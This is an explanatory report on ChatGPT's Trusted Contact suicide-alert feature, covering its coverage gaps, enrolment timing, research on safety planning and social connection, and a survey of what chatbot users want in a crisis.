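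There is no public sign that OpenAI has extended Trusted Contact to voice conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list several changes to voice between September and the end of October, including revised usage limits, connections to other apps and new voices, but don't mention Trusted Contact. Neither do the entries for 12 to 16 November in OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes. OpenAI could have added voice without announcing it, but until it confirms this, it is safer for users to assume that only typed conversations are covered.

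### Other places to talk

The one-account limit became easier to encounter on 30 October, when OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in its mobile apps and switch between them. Each account keeps its own chats and settings. Maya can now switch from her account with a trusted contact to her account without one in a few taps.

It is also unclear whether Trusted Contact covers temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history unless the user saves them. Since August, users have been able to let ChatGPT use its memory of them in temporary chats, which makes these chats more useful for personal conversations. Someone who doesn't want a record of suicidal thoughts might well choose a temporary chat.

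In late October, OpenAI also began letting some American subscribers use their phone's messaging app to text a "dot", an AI agent that works for them between conversations. OpenAI's help page on Trusted Contact doesn't mention dots or temporary chats. Users would learn much more from a short list of where the monitoring works than from the current description of it as a feature of personal accounts.

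### Why a crisis is a bad time to enrol

Raila told NPR that ChatGPT "may" tell a user to set up Trusted Contact if it detects suicidal thoughts and significant emotional distress while they are typing. She didn't say how often it does this or what wording it uses.

This shows the suggestion to people who may need the feature, but at a moment when the feature can do little for them. They have to choose someone, find that person's email address and complete the form. After trying it, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside thought this might be harder for someone very upset.

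The contact must then accept the invitation. If a man fills in the form at 11 pm on a Friday and his sister accepts at nine the next morning, ChatGPT can't alert her during those ten hours. She could take days to accept if she is travelling, and the invitation expires after a week.

The invitation might prompt her to call him anyway, since it contains his name and contact details. But it explains the role, and she wouldn't learn from it that he is in distress, so she could reasonably wait until after the weekend. He would do better to call her that night. ChatGPT could help him work out what to say, and suggest enrolling once he is safe.

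Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before a crisis begins. That would give the user and the contact time to discuss the role and deal with a missed invitation. It would also reach users who would never see a prompt triggered by distress because they show no signs of it that the software can recognise.

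### How OpenAI could ask more people

OpenAI could raise the subject at sign-up or in periodic reminders, as well as when a user is in distress. Each has different costs.

| When ChatGPT asks | Who sees the request | Time for a contact to accept | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | New users only | Usually enough | Many will skip it, and some will name a person without asking first |
| In a periodic reminder | New and existing users | Usually enough | Repeated requests become annoying, and people learn to ignore them |
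| During distress | Users whose typed messages raise concern | Possibly too little | The user may feel that ChatGPT is passing them on to someone else |

Asking for a trusted contact at sign-up would most closely resemble a doctor's office asking for an emergency contact, the comparison NPR used. But patients expect that question, and someone who installed ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may be surprised to read about suicide. To explain the feature honestly, OpenAI would also have to say that software scans conversations and that reviewers may read some of them. Some people would then be more guarded, but they would at least know about the monitoring before they confided anything.

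Hurrying people through the form could also backfire, because a friend who gets an unexplained invitation may decline it for good. A "remind me later" button would give new users time to ask the friend first.

A sign-up screen would not reach the hundreds of millions of people who already have accounts. A reminder could, but OpenAI would have to be careful about who gets one. Its August release notes describe homepage suggestions for some paying users, based partly on their past conversations. If Trusted Contact appeared among these suggestions after a week of sad messages, a user could take it as a diagnosis. Sending a reminder to every adult once or twice a year would avoid this. OpenAI could also use the reminder to ask people who already have a contact whether that person is still the right one.

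A prompt during distress is the best targeted of the three, but it may be least effective for the most isolated users. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to respond to a chatbot's nudge. An unwelcome suggestion could also lead a user to end a conversation in which ChatGPT might have persuaded them to call a helpline.

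The strongest case is therefore for an occasional reminder to everyone, with an optional question at sign-up for new users. The prompt during distress is still worth keeping as a backup if ChatGPT first encourages the person to contact someone directly. OpenAI could test this by showing different requests to randomly chosen groups of users and counting the contacts who accept and are still in the role months later. Counting invitations would be less useful, since a screen that pressures users could produce many that nobody answers.

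## What research says about involving a chosen person

OpenAI cites "expert guidance" for its premise that social connection protects against suicide, but Trusted Contact depends on three separate claims:

- People with close relationships are less likely to die by suicide.
- Naming someone in advance to turn to in a crisis reduces suicidal behaviour.
- An alert from a company to that person also reduces it.

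The evidence is much better for the first two than for the last.

### Social connection as a protective factor

OpenAI's premise matches standard American health guidance. *Risk and Protective Factors for Suicide*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists support from partners, friends and family, and feeling connected to others, as protective factors. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Promote Social Connectedness and Support*, in 2011 the CDC made connectedness its main strategy for preventing suicidal behaviour. The CDC defines connectedness broadly, including how close people are and whether they share resources, so the term covers much more than having one friend to call.

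The CDC says only that protective factors "may" make a suicide attempt less likely. Friends may keep a person safe, but depression can also make people withdraw from their friends, so depression could cause both their isolation and their suicide risk.

Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence. The National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts* describes one of the earliest in suicide prevention. Jerome Motto, a Californian psychiatrist, posted short letters to former hospital patients, saying for example that he hoped things were going well. The letters offered no therapy and asked for no reply. Patients who received them were less likely to die by suicide than those who had the usual care.

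Motto's result makes it more plausible that a friend's message could help. But his letters arrived regularly, whether or not the patient was in crisis, and patients weren't first warned that strangers might read a private conversation.

### Safety plans made with a clinician

Clinicians have tested the idea of naming people in advance as part of safety planning, a short intervention developed by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. A patient and a clinician write a personal plan together, usually with the six parts listed in *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*:

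1. signs that a crisis may be starting
2. ways the patient can cope alone
3. people who can distract them from suicidal thoughts
4. trusted family or friends who can help with the crisis
5. mental health services to contact
6. steps to keep means of suicide out of reach.

*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of safety planning at two American jails. The 800 participants had all attempted suicide in the past month or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. Staff randomly assigned them to enhanced standard care, with or without safety planning. The analysis covered the 655 who were released into the community. The safety planning group was offered one session in jail and four to eight phone calls over the next six months, all with the same clinician.

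| Average per person over a year | Standard care | With safety planning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide events (attempts, other suicidal behaviour, related hospital stays and deaths) | 3.11 | 1.82 | 42% fewer |
| Suicide attempts | 2.35 | 1.06 | 55% fewer |
| Weeks with active suicidal thoughts | 12.86 | 10.39 | Not statistically significant |

Safety planning had a clearer effect on people's behavior than on their thoughts. It didn't make them less likely to have a suicide event. About 45% of the safety planning group had none, compared with 47% of the standard care group. It mainly helped people who would otherwise have had many events. Twelve people in the safety planning group had ten or more, compared with 27 in the standard care group, which was smaller. Three people in the trial are known to have died by suicide, too few to show whether safety planning affected deaths.

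Weinstock and colleagues also checked whether safety planning worked by increasing people's sense of belonging. Belonging did not differ significantly between the groups and accounted for only 5.3% of the effect on suicide events. Of the study's results, this is the closest to OpenAI's premise, and it gives that premise little support. It doesn't rule out that a friend on the list helped, because the questionnaire asked about belonging in general and not about who called whom.

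*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) describes an earlier study that followed 1,640 patients from veterans' emergency departments for six months. Patients who received a safety plan and follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour than those who did not (3.0% compared with 5.3%), and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. The patients were not randomised. The study compared different hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

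A meta-analysis of six studies, with 3,536 adults, found a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour after safety planning but no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. House (2022) called the meta-analysis's conclusion "too sanguine" in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, a letter to the journal. Four of the six studies had a high risk of bias, and the estimated reduction fell to 29% after correction for possible unpublished studies.

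Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, which covered a wider range of methods, including short therapies, phone calls and letters. They reviewed 36 randomised trials with about 9,500 adults who had attempted suicide. According to the University of Zurich's *Brief Interventions Reduce Risk of Renewed Suicide Attempt*, people who received such help were 28% less likely to attempt suicide again over about ten months. Their suicidal thoughts also declined, mostly in the first few months.

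The evidence was strongest for short psychotherapy. Research on remote contact, such as calls and letters, was too sparse or mixed to support an equally firm conclusion. The National Elf Service reviewer asked whether these methods work because of their therapeutic content or because somebody has remembered the patient. If they work mainly because of their content, a call from an untrained friend may help much less.

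*Safety planning interventions to address suicidality in adults* (Rainbow, Russell and Melia, 2025) covers 20 studies, half of them randomised. The results generally favoured safety planning, including for suicidal thoughts, but only three studies drew on a theory of how it works.

The findings for younger people are weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, behaviour or attempts. Success with adults is therefore not evidence for ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

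### What a settings form leaves out

Trusted Contact borrows one part of a safety plan, the trusted friend or relative, and changes who makes the first move.

| | Safety plan | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | The patient, with a clinician's help | The user, with OpenAI's written advice |
| How many people | Usually room for several | One |
| What else it covers | Warning signs, coping, services and safer surroundings | ChatGPT offers helplines separately |
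| Who gets in touch | The patient | The user after a warning, or the contact after an alert |
| Follow-up | Often calls from a clinician | OpenAI describes none |
| If the person hides suicidal thoughts from clinicians | A clinician may never suggest a plan | Software may still flag what they type |

The studies tested whole safety plans, usually with follow-up, so they can't show how much naming a friend contributed. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026) concludes that safety planning appears to work better with follow-up calls and coordinated care than alone. Modest follow-up may be enough. In the jail trial, 86% of the safety planning group took at least one call, but only 27% completed four or more.

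A clinician can also question an unrealistic choice, such as a brother who never answers his phone. Someone who already has a safety plan could use it to choose a contact, and would have other people to call if the contact didn't answer.

The last row of the table shows an advantage of Trusted Contact. A clinician can make a safety plan only with a patient who admits to suicidal thoughts or is obviously in danger, but some people admit these thoughts first, or only, to a chatbot.

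### Whether an alert to someone else helps

The safety planning trials did not test messages from a company to a user's friend, and OpenAI's launch post cites no study of such messages. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* assesses whether apps let people set up personal safety contacts, but it bases this criterion on the evidence for safety planning. That evidence supports giving users a list of people to call, but it doesn't establish that software should prompt one of those people to call the user.

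Weinstock and colleagues mention a somewhat closer project, in which an American research centre is evaluating alerts sent to community clinicians when their clients leave jail, so that the clinicians can check in and assess suicide risk. But these alerts follow a recorded event, whereas Trusted Contact's follow a judgement about a conversation, and they go to professionals. Even if they clearly succeed, that wouldn't show that a similar message to a sister or flatmate works.

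Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR in August that someone who intends to die needs a human who is trained in assessing suicide risk and has the tools to get them into care. A trusted contact is unlikely to have that training but might persuade the user to see someone who does.

Alerts could also do harm. A false alarm might embarrass a user, and a contact who reacts with anger could make a crisis worse. A study would have to count these cases as well as the successes, because an average could hide both a large benefit to users with supportive contacts and some harm to others.

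OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any outcome data for Trusted Contact. It reported "good adoption" to NPR, but that describes use of the feature, not whether it made anyone safer. Before the launch, Futurism wrote that the efficacy of such a feature "remains to be seen", and that was still true in early December 2026.

A randomized trial of Trusted Contact would be difficult because OpenAI could hardly withhold alerts at random from users who had asked for them. It could instead remind a random group of users about the feature and compare them with everyone else, but any effect across the whole group would be tiny. Suppose the reminders led an extra 2% of the group to add a contact, and this cut suicide attempts among those people by a quarter. If they had the same risk as other users, attempts in the whole group would fall by only 0.5%. OpenAI would also need information from outside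 ChatGPT, such as hospital records.

Asking users and contacts what happened after each alert would be much easier. OpenAI would learn whether contacts reached the user, whether users welcomed the call, and how often the call led to professional help, though the answers couldn't prove that alerts prevent suicide.

### What chatbot users say they want in a crisis

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Just over half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication, or both.

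The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone tells a chatbot they are thinking of killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants then ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate. The researchers divided the replies into two groups of three.

| Resources or a handover | Continued engagement |
|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources immediately | Ask a few questions about safety, then give more tailored resources |
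| Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources | Ask what help they want, and stay in the conversation while offering options |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Keep talking, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear |

The reply that acknowledged the person and then showed resources ranked highest overall. People were divided over the reply that immediately connected the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Random ranking would have put each figure at about 17%.

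Varadarajan and colleagues compared groups of participants by taking each person's average rank for the engagement replies and subtracting their average rank for the resource and handover replies. Scores could range from −3, for someone who put all three resource and handover replies at the bottom, to +3, for someone who put them all at the top. Zero means no overall preference.

Support for resources and handovers averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The highest-risk group was therefore the least keen, but on average it was almost neutral rather than opposed.

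The score also combines two very different offers, a helpline number and a live connection to a person, so it can't show whether people at higher risk objected to the human, the standard resources, or both.

An immediate connection to a human also differs from an alert to a chosen friend. The survey didn't specify who the human would be, and many participants may have pictured a stranger on a crisis line. A Trusted Contact is someone the user picked earlier, who may not see the alert for hours. Some people who would refuse a stranger might accept a friend, while others might find a counsellor easier because they won't have to see that person in daily life.

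Participants were less divided on other questions. On average, they rated the importance of a chatbot detecting that they were in a crisis at 4.16 out of 5, and the importance of it being open about the limits of privacy at 4.34. A feature that warns the user before anyone else reads the conversation would fit these ratings, though the survey didn't ask about one.

The survey also offers some support for the warning's advice to contact someone. Participants whose chatbot had more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting a person they trusted. The odds were about twice as high for each step up in how often the chatbot suggested this. The survey found no such link for suggestions of professional or crisis support. Participants were relying on their memories of the past year, and those with supportive friends may have been more likely both to receive the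 suggestion and to follow it.

### The fear of being a burden

In a study by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason participants gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). By comparison, 30.7% said they wanted professional help but couldn't afford it. One participant who was already in therapy used AI to get through panic attacks because they didn't want to burden or worry anyone.

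The psychologist Jennifer Lockman raised this difficulty with NPR. She wasn't sure that a bot could help suicidal people get past the belief that they are a burden, but she thought the feature could be another opportunity for human support.

A person who feels like a burden has to overcome that feeling to name a contact. The warning may bring it back, since it tells them that a friend could soon be alerted. In the survey, 40.1% also said they had used AI because they had no one they trusted to talk to. Of the whole sample, 16.3% said AI was their only mental health support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. An alert might help these people most, but they may have nobody to name.

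Participants in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups, however, wanted to choose a trusted contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". Whiteside and her colleagues held the groups earlier in 2026 with members of their peer support groups, who have struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts and now sometimes use chatbots.

Whiteside and Lockman are largely describing different people. Members of a peer support group have already told others about their suicidal thoughts and know that doing so can help. Lockman was most doubtful about people who have never told anyone. The enthusiasm of the focus group members therefore doesn't show how a more secretive user would react. NPR also didn't say how many people took part in the focus groups.

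Whiteside also describes somebody the members "could reach out to" when they were under great stress. That sounds more like the one-click message to a friend that OpenAI considered in August 2025 and then dropped. The members may well have accepted an automatic alert too, but her account supports choosing a person early more clearly than it supports letting a company contact that person.

People may sometimes be wrong to fear being a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good the helpers would feel afterwards. They caution that this finding may not hold in a mental health crisis or an unsafe relationship. Where it does hold, talking to a friend before adding them as a contact could itself help, because the user hears the friend agree.

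### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Either view is hard to apply to a person like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT. She had left her job as a health policy analyst in 2024 and spent the summer travelling, when she climbed Kilimanjaro. That autumn she told her parents about anxiety and poor sleep, which they attributed to her job search. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died in early February 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact.

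Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. Her mother, Laura Reiley, shared them with NPR.

Lockman's concern could apply here, but NPR's account doesn't show that Rottenberg thought of herself as a burden. She might have been ashamed, afraid of being sent to hospital, or unwilling to frighten her parents. Any of these could have kept her from naming a contact or led her to remove one later.

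She had plenty of people she could have named, which somewhat supports Whiteside's argument. If the feature had existed and she had seen it during her summer of travel, she might have added her best friend without much thought. An alert might then have reached that friend in the winter, but only if the software and the reviewers had recognised the danger.

ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she ever used it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The conversations show what Rottenberg told ChatGPT, but not whether she would have told someone else if it hadn't been there, or what would have saved her.
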